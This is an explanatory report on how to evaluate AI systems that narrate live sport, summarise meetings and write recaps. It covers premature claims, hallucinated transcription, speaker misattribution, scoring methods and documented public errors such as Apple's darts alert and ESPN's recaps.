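A model's expectations are often right in the short term. *Foresight* (Neupane, Bartaula and colleagues, 2026) stopped videos at different times before an event and tested whether models could anticipate it. A model that received no video scored 0.217, and one that saw the event itself scored 0.508. When the videos stopped two seconds before the event, the combined score for several models was about three-quarters of the way from the lower score to the higher one, or roughly 0.44. When they stopped thirty seconds before, it was only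 about a tenth of the way.

This ability can help a live system prepare. Foresight runs two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B. One takes in the video continuously, while the other decides when to check it and what to look for. If the user wants to know about goals and a player dribbles into the penalty area, the second copy can schedule an earlier check, raise the frame rate from one to eight per second, and set the next question to "has the ball crossed the line?" The system is then ready to report a goal promptly, but it replies only when its confidence in the evidence passes a threshold.

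Foresight scored 23.0 out of 100 on OmniPro, a benchmark for unprompted replies, compared with 13.5 for the best competing system. Neupane and colleagues had tuned Foresight's thresholds on a fifth of the benchmark and tested it on the rest. When they removed its control over the next check and the next question, the overall score fell to 18.6, but the timing score barely changed, from 43.7 to 43.2. In this test, planning ahead seems to have improved the content of the system's replies more than their timing. Removing its control over the frame rate did not change the overall score.

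The same cues can produce a premature claim. Two seconds before the outcome, footage of a goal may look almost identical to footage of a save. A model that treats a likely goal as a completed one will announce it too early and sometimes be wrong. OmniPro wouldn't always penalise announcing a real goal early, because it accepts replies up to three seconds before or after an event.

A premature claim can also affect later reports. Neupane and colleagues found that after a false alarm, Foresight sometimes kept reporting the event even when later frames didn't support it. Giving the model a history of what it had observed and already reported made this much less common but didn't eliminate it. A safer design uses the model's expectations to decide when to look more closely, but requires new visual evidence before reporting a result.

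### Four edits for testing a live narrator

An evaluator can apply the same methods to a live soccer narrator by editing a few clips from real matches:

| Edit | How to make it | Faithful narration | Sign of expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut out the goal and keep the crowd noise | Replace the pictures of the shot and celebrations with midfield play from the same match | Describes the midfield play and perhaps the roar | "It's a goal!" |
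| Replace a scored penalty with a miss | Keep the run-up, then cut to a similar penalty that goes wide | Reports the miss after it happens | Reports a goal, or gives any result before the kick |
| Swap the shirt colours | Exchange the two teams' colours and tell the system which team wears which | Credits each action to the team now wearing that colour | Keeps crediting the stronger or better-known team |
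| Feed a still picture | Repeat one frame of a player about to shoot for 30 seconds, without sound | Stays silent or says that the picture is frozen | Reports a shot, save or goal |

For the missing goal, the evaluator should remove the human commentator's voice and hide the scoreboard, since either could reveal the goal. Playing the same pictures without sound shows whether the crowd noise caused a false claim. If the system reports a goal only when the roar is included, it is treating the noise as proof. "The crowd thinks that's in" would be acceptable, because it doesn't claim that the ball crossed the line. For a system that takes no audio, this edit tests only its response to the pictures.

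The penalty edit is a particularly clear test of premature claims. The original and edited versions are identical until the cut, so a system that says "He scores!" before then is guessing which result will follow.

Changing shirt colours takes more care, because faces, numbers and hair still identify the original players. Wide shots hide most of these clues, and the evaluator should score only the team named, not the player. The scoreboard's team colours must match the new shirts, or the system will receive contradictory evidence.

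Each version should run at live speed in a fresh session, so that commentary on one can't influence the next. The evaluator should also run the unedited clip and, as with paired questions, give credit only if the system handles both the edited and unedited versions correctly.

### Is edited video a fair test?

Edited video can look unnatural. A sudden change of camera angle or a smudged shirt may confuse a system that works well on ordinary broadcasts, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the system reported what it expected. Lee and colleagues accept that their inserted clips create artifacts, but reply that advertisements and television series also join unrelated scenes. Soccer broadcasts similarly cut to replays or the crowd.

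That reply covers abrupt cuts, but not recoloured shirts or a crowd that roars at midfield play. Control edits test more directly whether the editing itself causes the mistakes. The evaluator can replace one scored penalty with another, using the same kind of cut, or slightly change the shade of both teams' shirts without swapping them. These edits alter the picture but not the correct report. If the system makes just as many mistakes on them, the editing is probably the cause. If it fails mainly when the outcome changes, expectation is a better explanation.

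Evaluators can also test the system on archive footage of missed penalties, disallowed goals and near misses that made the crowd roar. If it reports goals in these clips as well as in the edited ones, viewers will encounter the same error. Evaluators still can't use the error rate on edited clips to estimate the rate in a normal match, because they edited every clip so that the usual outcome would be wrong.

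## Evaluating summaries of meetings and conversations

AI systems usually summarise a meeting in three stages. A speech recogniser turns the audio into words, another program labels who spoke them, and a language model summarises the labelled transcript. Each stage can add something that never happened. The recogniser can transcribe a sentence that nobody said, the labelling program can attribute a promise to the wrong colleague, and the language model can report a suggestion as a decision.

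The language model works only from the transcript, but the whole system should be judged against the recording. An evaluator who checks the summary only against the automatic transcript will miss every mistake that came from transcription.

### Testing each stage with a correct transcript

To find the stage at fault, an evaluator can replace the automatic transcript with one that people have corrected, then run the same language model again. Correcting the words first and the speaker labels second separates those two stages. The figures here are invented:

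| Transcript given to the language model | Unsupported claims in the summary |
|---|---|
| Automatic words, automatic speaker labels | 12% |
| Correct words, automatic speaker labels | 9% |
| Correct words, correct speaker labels | 4% |

The evaluator checks all three summaries against the fully correct transcript. In this example, wrong words account for three percentage points, wrong labels for five and the language model for the other four. Correcting the labels first might give a slightly different split, because the two kinds of error can combine. A language model's output also varies from run to run, so averaging several summaries for each row is safer.

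Evaluators can do less work by keeping the original summary and also checking each false claim against the automatic transcript. If that transcript supports the claim, the error came from an earlier stage; otherwise, the language model introduced it.

*Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* checks notes claim by claim against a reference transcript. This shows how accurate the whole system is, but not which stage failed. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* follows known errors from one stage to the next. It tested two AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinician's note, on simulated medical consultations containing 20 interpreter errors. Eleven of the errors reached one scribe's notes, and 12 reached the other's. Errors in interpreting the patient were far more likely to reach the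 notes (8 and 10 out of 10) than errors in interpreting the clinician (3 and 2 out of 10). These rates are rough because there were only 20 errors, but the method would also work for meetings if an evaluator changed a few words in a correct transcript and counted how many of the changes reached the summary.

### Recognisers that write what nobody said

The best-known evidence of invented speech, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran 13,140 short interview clips through OpenAI's Whisper in April and May 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers looked for clips where two runs produced different extra text, then checked them by hand. Whisper had invented text for 187 clips, or 1.4%. In one, a speaker described calling the fire department to rescue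 a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". Of the 312 transcriptions with invented text, 38% included violence, false associations such as made-up names, or false authority such as fake web links.

The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invention identical in both runs. Inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for other speakers (1.2%), and more common in clips with longer pauses. By December 2023, 12 of the 187 clips still produced inventions.

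Koenecke and colleagues found no similar inventions by five competitors' services and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they made this comparison on the 187 clips where Whisper had failed, which favoured the competitors. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of Whisper and three NVIDIA recognisers on recordings of earnings calls, and all seven invented words. Annotators found inventions in 21.4% to 43.8% of the 3,611 clips, depending on the recogniser. These rates are far above normal because the researchers had chosen the clips on which the recognisers disagreed most.

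*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) better shows how much the recording matters. An automatic check flagged 0.39% of clips from the same collection of earnings calls, but 2.94% of clips from AMI, a set of meetings recorded with distant microphones. The check detects only long repetitions and words transcribed where there is no speech, so it misses invented phrases in the middle of real speech.

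Transcription is hardest when nobody is speaking. Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 silent clips and 97.0% of 600 music clips. If a lone full stop counts as output, both figures are 100%. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 40.3% for the same model on non-speech audio. The sounds and settings differed, so the gap doesn't mean that Whisper got worse. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four other recognisers wrote text for 25% to 36% of noise-only files.

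Many inventions are short, but they can still do harm in a meeting. "Okay" and "yeah" were on the list of inventions for all seven recognisers that Barański and colleagues tested, and "yes" was on six. If a recogniser adds "okay" after a proposal, the language model may reasonably report that the group agreed. A low word error rate doesn't rule out inventions, which occurred in clips with error rates as low as 6.25%.

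Training a speech recogniser to write nothing when no one is speaking can make it miss real speech. One version of Whisper, trained partly on non-speech audio, wrote words for 16.7% of Zolkepli's silent clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for Whisper large-v3. Zolkepli then trained models on both silence and synthetic recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best one wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases. An evaluator should test a meeting system on both pauses and short spoken replies such as "no".

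### Crediting the right speaker

Word error rate ignores who spoke, so a transcript with every word right but two speakers swapped would have an error rate of zero. In *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Nolan and Burke (2026) therefore counted speech assigned to the wrong speaker separately from wrong words. They also examined whether overlapping speech and changes of speaker contributed to the errors.

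An evaluator can calculate the share of a meeting's words credited to the wrong person, then repeat the calculation for turns that contain a promise, a vote or an objection. Errors in those turns usually matter more than a mislabelled "mm-hm", because crediting "I'll do it" to the wrong person gives them a task they never accepted. The test should also include speech from outside the meeting, such as a television, because a system may treat it as a participant's words. Film dialogue ended up in a police report this way.

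### The error types in DIAL-SUMMER

Correct speaker labels don't guarantee a correct summary. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) lists ten ways a summary can misreport a conversation. The first five concern speakers and turns, and the rest concern what someone said within a turn. The examples in the table are invented. The last column shows GPT-5's balanced accuracy in detecting each error, which is the average of its accuracy on summaries with the error and on summaries without it. Guessing scores 50%.

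| Error type | Example from a meeting | GPT-5 as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn sequence | An objection comes before the proposal it answered | 78.4 |
| Missed turn | A colleague's warning is missing | 82.9 |
| Speaker misattribution | Omar's promise becomes Dana's | 70.8 |
| Speaker identity bias | "She" for a person whose gender nobody mentioned | No cases found |
| Viewpoint distortion | "Sales are up", when Dana only said they were | 78.0 |
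| Wrong linking | The printing budget becomes the venue budget | 68.8 |
| Changed meaning | A question becomes a statement | 55.0 |
| Extrinsic conversation | A remark that nobody made | 62.8 |
| Extrinsic context | A reason that the summariser supplied | 72.9 |
| Missed conversation | One detail of a longer remark is missing | Not tested |

The researchers applied the list to 192 summaries by Llama 3.3 70B. Of these, 70.3% had at least one invention or distortion, 29.7% missed a whole turn, and 73.4% missed at least one detail. Ramnath and colleagues call the missed-detail standard "extremely harsh", because a summary has to leave things out. Most types of error affected one sentence per summary on average, so the 70.3% doesn't mean most of the content was wrong.

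Invented material tended to appear at the end of the summary, where the model often added a closing comment. Missed turns came mostly from the middle of the conversation. A reviewer with little time could therefore check the summary's last sentences and the middle of the meeting first.

The conversations were written chats between one person and an AI assistant, so there was no audio to transcribe and the speakers were easy to distinguish. A meeting with eight people would probably lead to more errors about who said what.

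GPT-5 was barely better than guessing at detecting changes of meaning, and the other three judges scored between 47.8% and 51.9%. Ramnath and colleagues suggest that the models accept changes of meaning that people mark as errors. Newer models may do better, but some of the most serious mistakes in a meeting summary are changes of meaning, so the evaluator should plant several when testing a judge.

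### Scoring a short meeting

Suppose that Dana, Omar and Priya meet to plan a product launch. Dana suggests moving the launch to 9 May, but they leave the decision open. Omar promises to ask the printer for a quote. Priya reports that the security test is not finished and warns that payments fail on older phones. They agree to meet again on Friday. The system's summary has four claims:

| What happened | What the summary reports | Result | Where the error may have started |
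|---|---|---|---|
| Dana suggested 9 May | The team decided on 9 May | Unsupported: changed meaning | The recogniser added "okay" after the suggestion |
| Omar promised to get a quote | Dana will get a quote | Unsupported: wrong speaker | Omar's words had Dana's label |
| The security test is not finished | The security test is finished | Unsupported: changed meaning | The recogniser wrote "now" for "not" |
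| Priya warned about payments | Nothing | Omission: missed turn | The recogniser dropped the sentence |
| They agreed to meet on Friday | They will meet on Friday | Supported | No error |

In each case, the language model could also have made the mistake from a correct transcript, so the evaluator has to check.

One of the four claims is supported, so precision is 1/4 = 0.25. The summary correctly reports one of the five things that happened, so recall is 1/5 = 0.20. Each of the three false claims lowers both scores, because the summary states something untrue in place of what happened. The missing warning lowers only recall.

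These scores depend on strict matching. A judge that asked only whether the summary covered the launch date would count the false decision as a success. Each reference entry should therefore record whether the group proposed, agreed or rejected something. Partial credit for "someone will get a quote" would also be too generous, since the main reason to record a task is to show who has to do it.

The most dangerous mistake would hardly change the word error rate. In a 6,000-word meeting, writing "now" for "not" raises it by less than 0.02 percentage points. Counts of false decisions, misassigned tasks and reversed statements per meeting are more useful.

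Measuring recall also requires someone to decide what was worth reporting. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) uses minutes written by a person as the standard. Under its rules, "the meeting lasted two hours" can be true and still not belong in the summary. Two annotators agreed well on such judgements, with kappas of about 0.8. But a minute-taker can overlook a warning or leave out an awkward one, so a second person should check the minutes against the transcript.

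### Benchmarks built on real meetings

*What's Wrong?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2024) released QMSum Mistake, a set of 200 machine-written meeting summaries in which people marked nine types of error. The meetings averaged about 9,070 words and the summaries 117. The paper then tested how well GPT-4 Turbo detected the errors, either checking for every type at once or using a separate instance for each type. The table shows six of the nine types.

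| Error type | Summaries with the error (%) | Accuracy, all types at once (%) | Accuracy, one type at a time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic left out | 81.0 | 81.5 | 90.0 |
| Topic mentioned without its details | 79.0 | 82.2 | 84.5 |
| Hallucination | 62.0 | 59.0 | 72.0 |
| Irrelevant content | 51.0 | 59.0 | 81.0 |
| Wrong order or logic | 47.0 | 62.5 | 87.0 |
| Wrong person or reference | 19.0 | 63.0 | 91.5 |

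The models that wrote these summaries and the model that judged them are obsolete, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The advantage of checking one error type at a time is more likely to hold for newer models. Even with that method, the judge scored 72.0% on hallucination, only ten points better than always answering "yes". It sometimes confused hallucinations with omissions or wrong references.

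The same group's scoring method, MESA, builds on this result. *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (2024) describes a separate evaluator for each error type, with several AI agents discussing the verdict. The method finds possible errors, rates their severity, and combines the ratings into a score for each type. Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, used MESA to test a system that extracts and checks facts before it writes. Hallucination and omission scores improved by two points on a five-point scale. GPT models both wrote and scored the summaries, so the scoring model may have missed some of the writing model's mistakes.

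Other benchmarks draw on MeetingBank, a collection of city council meetings. TofuEval, published in 2024, uses 100 conversations from MeetingBank and a set of media interviews. Human annotators judged each sentence of the summaries. The conversations are at most about 1,300 tokens long, much shorter than a typical meeting. Koupaee and colleagues later added their ambiguity labels to TofuEval's MeetingBank summaries.

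In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on a benchmark of 1,800 conversations. These included 300 full-length meetings, which averaged 10,261 tokens and eight speakers. The researchers scored summaries on completeness, the share of key facts that a summary covers, and faithfulness, the share of its claims that the transcript supports.

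| Model | Completeness on meetings (%) | Faithfulness on meetings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.7 | 98.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.6 | 97.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.9 | 97.0 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 39.3 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 97.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.2 | 97.9 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 19.2 | 96.9 |

Omission was clearly the larger problem, though newer models have since replaced most of the models tested. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, covered far more key facts than DeepSeek-V3 but was slightly less faithful. Zhou and colleagues found a similar trade-off in several other models.

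A faithfulness score of 98.2% still allows for regular errors. Summaries across the benchmark averaged about 22 claims, and at that length GPT-5 would make one unsupported claim in every two or three meeting summaries. These claims can be quite plausible. *Averaging Bias* (2026) describes a summary from another set of meetings that listed screen size and speech recognition as important features of a remote control the group was designing, although the transcript mentioned neither.

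The true error rate is probably higher than the table suggests. Zhou and colleagues compared the judge with people and found a balanced accuracy of 87.1%. The judge accepted about 98% of GPT-5's claims, so it can't have rejected many true ones. Its mistakes must therefore have been mostly accepting false claims, perhaps a quarter of them. The benchmark also starts from a transcript, so it measures only the last of the three stages.

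### What clinical notes can teach

Medicine has some of the clearest human checks of summarised speech. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians marked 12,999 sentences from 18 versions of a note-writing system. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47% (about 191 sentences) and an omission rate of 3.45%. They judged 44% of the hallucinations could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

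Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, instead measured the share of notes that contained each kind of error. In a 2024 trial at the University of California, Davis, physicians reviewed 356 draft notes from their own appointments. They found omissions in 18% of the notes, invented information in 11.5%, and real information that the AI had included by mistake or misattributed in 9.3%. In 5.3% of the notes, an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

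The gap between 1.47% and 11.5% may be largely due to the different units counted. If 1.47% of sentences are invented and the errors are independent, about 14% of ten-sentence notes and 36% of thirty-sentence notes will contain at least one invented sentence. The physicians in the second study also relied on memory, typically about four hours after the appointment, so they may have missed some errors.

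Neither figure is a good estimate for meetings. A consultation usually has two or three speakers and follows a familiar pattern, and a clinician who was present is supposed to check the note. A meeting may have many more speakers, and its summary may go unchecked. Even within medicine, *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Ward rounds in intensive care, where several staff discuss a patient, are closer to a meeting, but *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* says researchers still need to study how speech recognition errors on these rounds affect the notes.

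The methods for evaluating meeting summaries apply to live narration better than the error rates do. People who attended a meeting can mark each sentence of the summary as supported or invented, list what is missing and rate the possible harm. Checking the summary against a recording would catch errors that attendees miss because they have forgotten what was said.

### Summaries that change during the meeting

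Some systems show a running summary while people are still talking. The benchmarks described above score only finished summaries, but a running summary can be right when it appears and wrong ten minutes later. Suppose that a group agrees on a launch date at 10:05, changes it at 10:15 and finishes at 10:30:

| Time | Date the group has agreed | Date on the screen | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:06 | 9 May | 9 May | Right |
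| 10:15 | 16 May | 9 May | Out of date |
| 10:18 | 16 May | 16 May | Corrected after three minutes |
| 10:25 | 16 May | 9 May | Wrong again after a rewrite |

Scoring only the final text would give the system no credit for the date. Scoring each claim only when it first appears would give full credit. The evaluator should instead save every version with its time and compare it with what the group had said by then. One useful measure is:

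- Accuracy over time = minutes for which correct claims were on screen / minutes for which any claims were on screen

If several claims are on screen at once, the evaluator adds up the minutes for each. Here, the date was on screen for 24 minutes and right for 16 of them, so the score is 16/24 = 0.67. The evaluator also needs to measure recall at each moment, as the share of the important points made so far that the screen shows. Allowing a short delay, such as one minute, avoids penalising the system for normal processing time.

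Corrections need their own scores:

- Correction rate = wrong or outdated claims that the system later fixed / all wrong or outdated claims
- Correction delay = time from when a claim became wrong until the system fixed it
- Damage rate = revisions that made a correct claim wrong / all revisions

In the example, the claim became wrong twice and the system fixed it once, so the correction rate is 50%. One of the two revisions did damage, so the damage rate is also 50%. Damage is a particular risk if the system builds each new summary from its earlier one, because an old mistake or an outdated date can return.

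If a live summary corrects a date without marking the change, the correction may not help someone who read "9 May" at 10:10 and then left. "Launch moved from 9 May to 16 May" is more useful to a returning reader than the new date alone, so the evaluator should record whether the system marks its changes.

Evaluators should count claims that were wrong from the start separately from claims that went out of date. If a live summary shows a decision at 10:05 when Dana has only suggested it, the claim is premature and counts as wrong from the start, even if the group adopts the suggestion at 10:20.

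## Documented failures in public use

Journalists have reported some errors in AI narration that reaches thousands of readers, while mistakes in meeting summaries usually stay among the people who attended. Most of the documented cases involve captions, alerts and written recaps. None of the cases below involves an AI voice misreporting a real match live on air, though companies have begun to use such voices in sport and games.

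| Date | System | Output | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| December, probably 2023 | Player tracking for NBA basketball broadcasts | On-screen graphic | Put a shooter off the court |
| July 2024 | Catch Me Up, in Wimbledon's app | Player profile | Wrong ranking and number of wins |
| September 2024 | Recap software at the US sports network ESPN | Match recap | Left out a star's farewell |
| January 2025 | Apple Intelligence | Phone alert | Named a champion before the final |
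| October 2025 | Grok, the AI assistant on X | News summary | Gave a final score in the third quarter |
| October 2025 | Gemini for Home, Google's camera service | Camera alert | Reported a dog as a deer |
| December 2025 | Software that drafts police reports | Draft report | Turned an officer into a frog |
| April 2026 | A radio station's caption tool, reportedly AI | Video caption | Gave ice hockey a fourth period |
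| July 2026 | ESPN's recap software | Headline | Named the wrong winner, which ESPN blames on an editor |

### Results announced too early

In January 2025, some iPhone users received an alert that began "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship". Littler, a darts player, had won only his semi-final, and the final was hours away. The alert came from Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that combines notifications into a short summary. According to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*, the system had summarised a BBC story about the semi-final.

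The alert's other two items, about South Korea and flu cases, were accurate. Another summary that day included the correct news that Littler would play in the final and the false claim that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The false claim appears to have come from a story about a different player, Joao Lucas Reis da Silva. The BBC explains that most people's summaries are probably unique, because each phone groups different notifications. Someone testing a single phone could easily see only the correct version, so an evaluator would need to test the same story in many combinations of notifications.

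An evaluator who knew nothing about darts or tennis could have caught both errors by comparing each claim with the notification it came from. The BBC called for an urgent fix. Apple promised an update to make clearer which notifications were AI summaries, according to the Irish Examiner's *Apple says it will update AI feature after inaccurate news alerts*. A clearer label may make readers more cautious, but the alert would still contain the false claim.

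Midway through the third quarter of an NFL game in October 2025, Grok's headline gave the San Francisco 49ers a 28–24 win over the Los Angeles Rams. The score at the time was 20–7, as Lerner reported for Awful Announcing, a sports media website. The story under the headline credited the 49ers' quarterback with 212 passing yards and described a decisive touchdown in the fourth quarter, which had not begun.

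According to a notice, Grok had summarised posts on X and could make mistakes. Such posts can include predictions and jokes. Without the posts behind this story, nobody can tell whether Grok invented the result or repeated it from a post. If Grok repeated it, the story was false even though it matched its source.

Comparing the story's publication time with a live score feed would have shown that the claim was premature. Lerner mentions no correction.

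### Wrong facts in profiles and captions

IBM (2023) announced that its watsonx software would produce spoken commentary with captions for all video highlights of the 2023 Wimbledon tournament, so the system described finished matches rather than live play. *Wimbledon's new Catch Me Up AI feature* (ITPro, 2024) reports that pundits worried it would replace human commentators. They were objecting to the use of AI, which isn't evidence that the commentary contained false claims. Comparing each claim with the match data would have shown whether it was accurate.

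The tournament reportedly dropped the feature the following year, although Kevin Farrar of IBM UK told ITPro that it had become part of a new feature, Catch Me Up. Catch Me Up generated short written profiles of players before and after their matches, using data from earlier tournaments and outside statistics about players' form and careers.

When Catch Me Up went live in July 2024, its profile of Emma Raducanu called her the British number one and credited her with 11 wins that year. She was actually the British number three and had won 14 matches. The feature also described a match between Zhang Shuai and Daria Kasatkina as a clash between "up-and-coming" players, according to Electronic Specifier's *AI writer at Wimbledon criticised for errors*, which cites The Guardian. Zhang was 35 and had won two grand slam doubles titles.

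Fans pointed out the mistakes on X, and corrections soon appeared in the app. IBM says people check all the AI-generated content, so the reviewers apparently missed these errors. Farrar told ITPro that mistakes were to be expected at this stage and should become less frequent during the tournament. The All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, called the feature a pilot.

An evaluator could have caught the wrong ranking and win count by checking official statistics. Finding the cause would also require seeing the data the system received, since an out-of-date file might have listed 11 wins. "Up-and-coming" is a judgement, but its plain meaning hardly fits a 35-year-old champion.

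In April 2026, the San Francisco Bay Area sports station 95.7 The Game posted a clip of its hosts discussing the San Jose Sharks' 4–3 comeback win over the Anaheim Ducks. The caption wrongly described the Sharks as having been two goals behind in the fourth period. Ice hockey has three periods, and Keeley (2026), also writing for Awful Announcing, adds that the Sharks had never trailed by more than one goal.

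Adam Copeland, a host at the rival station KNBR, mocked the caption on X and later wrote that sources inside 95.7 had told him the station used AI for its captions. The Facebook post then disappeared, while the clip stayed on TikTok with a different caption. The errors are certain, but the evidence that AI wrote them is a competitor's account of what unnamed sources told him. The input to the caption tool isn't public.

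A rule that allows only three periods and overtime would have caught the fourth period. The two-goal deficit is harder to detect because a team can win 4–3 after trailing by two, so the evaluator needs the score after every goal to catch it.

### An accurate recap without the main event

ESPN's most criticised recap may have contained no false statements. It covered the last professional match of Alex Morgan, a soccer player who had won two World Cups. Her team, the San Diego Wave, lost 4–1 to the North Carolina Courage on 8 September 2024. According to San Diego Wave FC (2024), the match stopped in the 13th minute, matching her shirt number, and she took off her boots in the centre of the field with her teammates around her.

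ESPN published a 215-word AI-generated recap at 8:52 that evening. It described the goals and praised one of Morgan's teammates but didn't mention Morgan. Awful Announcing (2024) acknowledges that everything in the recap was arguably accurate. ESPN had promised that a human editor would review every recap, and it is unclear whether the editor overlooked Morgan's farewell or considered it unimportant. ESPN also published an article about Morgan by a human writer. ESPN added her to the recap at 8:59 the next morning.

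Precision would not have revealed the omission, and even recall might have looked good. If the reference listed the match's five goals and the farewell, a recap that correctly reported only the goals would have 100% precision and 5/6 (83%) recall. Giving the farewell a weight of 5 and each goal a weight of 1 would lower recall to 5/10 (50%).

That calculation works only if the reference includes the farewell. An event log would list a substitution in the 13th minute, normally a minor event. Someone who knew why the crowd was there would have to add the substitution's significance, preferably before reading the recap.

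### What cameras and microphones picked up

Gemini for Home writes descriptions of what a home camera records. In October 2025, the technology site Ars Technica reported that one alert read, "Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room." The camera had recorded a dog, according to Android Headlines, which repeated the report.

According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, motion, a person, an animal, a package or a vehicle triggers a recording, which the AI then describes. If audio is on, the description can also mention nine kinds of non-verbal sound, including a barking dog, but if the dog were quiet, the AI would have only the images to work from.

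Splitting the alert into claims shows that an animal did enter the room and only its species was wrong. "Unexpectedly" is a comment that makes the false claim more alarming. Edited clips test for a bias towards common events, but this alert reported a deer instead of a dog, which is far more common in family rooms. An evaluator would be more likely to find this mistake by measuring precision for each kind of animal on ordinary recordings from homes with pets.

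A wrong description can affect more than one alert. Owners can search their recordings using the AI descriptions, so a search for the dog might miss this clip. Google also sends an evening summary of each day's events, which may repeat the error. Owners can mark a description as wrong and explain why, but they have to notice the mistake first.

Other users of the service reported people who weren't there. Android Authority's *Google Home is hallucinating fictional identities* (2025) describes three cases from Reddit, none of which anyone has verified:

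- One user learned that "Michael" had taken out the trash. The user had done it himself, and nobody called Michael lived there.
- A man who lives alone received a summary of his day under the name Sarah. It also mentioned two dogs, but he has one.
- Another user's device reported that his friend David had visited and vacuumed the living room. David had not visited, and nobody had vacuumed.

In the first case, the system described a real event but got the name wrong. In the third, it invented both the visit and the cleaning. Google replied that it was investing heavily in more accurate identification. Better face recognition might stop the system from calling a resident Michael, but misidentification doesn't explain why it reported vacuuming that never happened.

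Background sound caused the best-known police error. In December 2025, an AI-generated report stated that an officer in Heber City, Utah, had turned into a frog. The officer's body camera had recorded sound from *The Princess and the Frog*, a Disney film playing nearby, as Sergeant Rick Keel confirmed in FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* adds that the film's dialogue had confused the program. The department was testing two products, Code Four and Draft One, and neither news report states clearly which one was responsible.

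The words were in the recording, so a judge with an unlabelled transcript might have accepted the claim as supported. Comparing the report with the video, or with a transcript that marked the film as background sound, would have shown the error. Keel said the department had learned from the case how important it is to correct AI-generated reports.

The department then staged a traffic stop for FOX 13 News to see whether the software would produce another strange report. The report was fairly normal but still needed corrections. A single mock stop is weak evidence of how the software performs in a noisy room. A better test would repeat the same scene with different films and programmes playing in the background and count the claims in the reports that came from them. Some of the background dialogue should be believable in a police report, such as a threat or a confession, because an officer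 would be less likely to notice that error than one about a frog.

### Errors outside the language model

Sometimes the data is wrong before an AI system writes anything. Scientific American's *AI Is Helping Referee Games in Major Sports Leagues, but Limitations Remain* describes a basketball game in December, probably in 2023, when a broadcast graphic showed that Peyton Watson of the Denver Nuggets had made a corner shot from 30 feet. That distance would have put him off the court, behind the opposing team's bench. The NBA's tracking system calculates such distances from camera images, so the error was already in the data available to commentators or language models.

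Meredith Wills, a sports data scientist, told the magazine that tracking software has to distinguish the ball from ten moving players and may mistake a spectator's hat for it. Real-time systems may also give up some accuracy for speed. An NBA spokesperson described the problems as "early bumps in the road" for the new system. The graphics appeared during live play, so nobody had time to review them.

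If a commentary system had received this number and reported a 30-foot shot, the claim would have been false but faithful to the data feed, so a check against the feed would have passed it. A check against the video would have rejected it. An NBA court is 50 feet wide and the hoop is midway between the sidelines, so a player in the corner can't be much more than 26 feet away. A rule based on that limit would also have rejected Watson's 30 feet, but it wouldn't catch a 22-foot shot recorded as 25 feet. To find smaller errors, an evaluator has to measure a sample of shots independently.

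Mistakes can also occur after the AI system has finished. In July 2026, ESPN published a recap of a Summer League basketball game under the headline "Rockets' Thornton sparks Nuggets to win". The Houston Rockets had beaten the Denver Nuggets 97–86. The page listed ESPN Generative AI Services as the author.

The incorrect headline on ESPN's AI-generated article stayed up from Saturday to Monday. ESPN then replaced it with a version missing the word "win", which it corrected later that day. A spokesperson told Front Office Sports that a human had made the mistakes while editing, and that an editor reads every article and publishes it manually (*ESPN Blames Human for Headline Error in AI Article*, 2026).

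The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without the software's original draft. Evaluators should therefore save both the draft and the published version and score them separately, so that an editor's mistake doesn't lower the precision score of a draft that named the right winner. The published headline was wrong in either case, and comparing it with the final score would have caught the error.

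### Spoken commentary

Documented errors in spoken AI commentary are scarce, and the clearest examples come from demonstrations and simulations. At a research conference in 2019, IBM showed a system that commented on five short soccer clips. Fortune (2019) reported that the system described at least one pass along the sideline as a cross-field kick, and announced a goal in the same flat voice as a shot that went far wide. Mislabelling the pass is an error of event type, which measuring precision would have shown. The flat delivery isn't a false claim, but a listener might not have realised that anything important had happened. Five clips are too few to estimate the system's error rate.

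In 2026, the main public dispute about AI voices concerned jobs. The game studio Embark Studios published a highlight reel from qualifying matches for a tournament in its game *The Finals*. Parrish (2026) reports in *Major Esports Tournament Replaced Caster Commentary With AI Voices* that two AI voices, Scotty and June, replaced the people who had commentated on the matches. One of those commentators complained that the AI voices had quoted them. Embark apologised, and the video is no longer online. None of the reported complaints concerned a false claim about the play, and the reel wasn't live.

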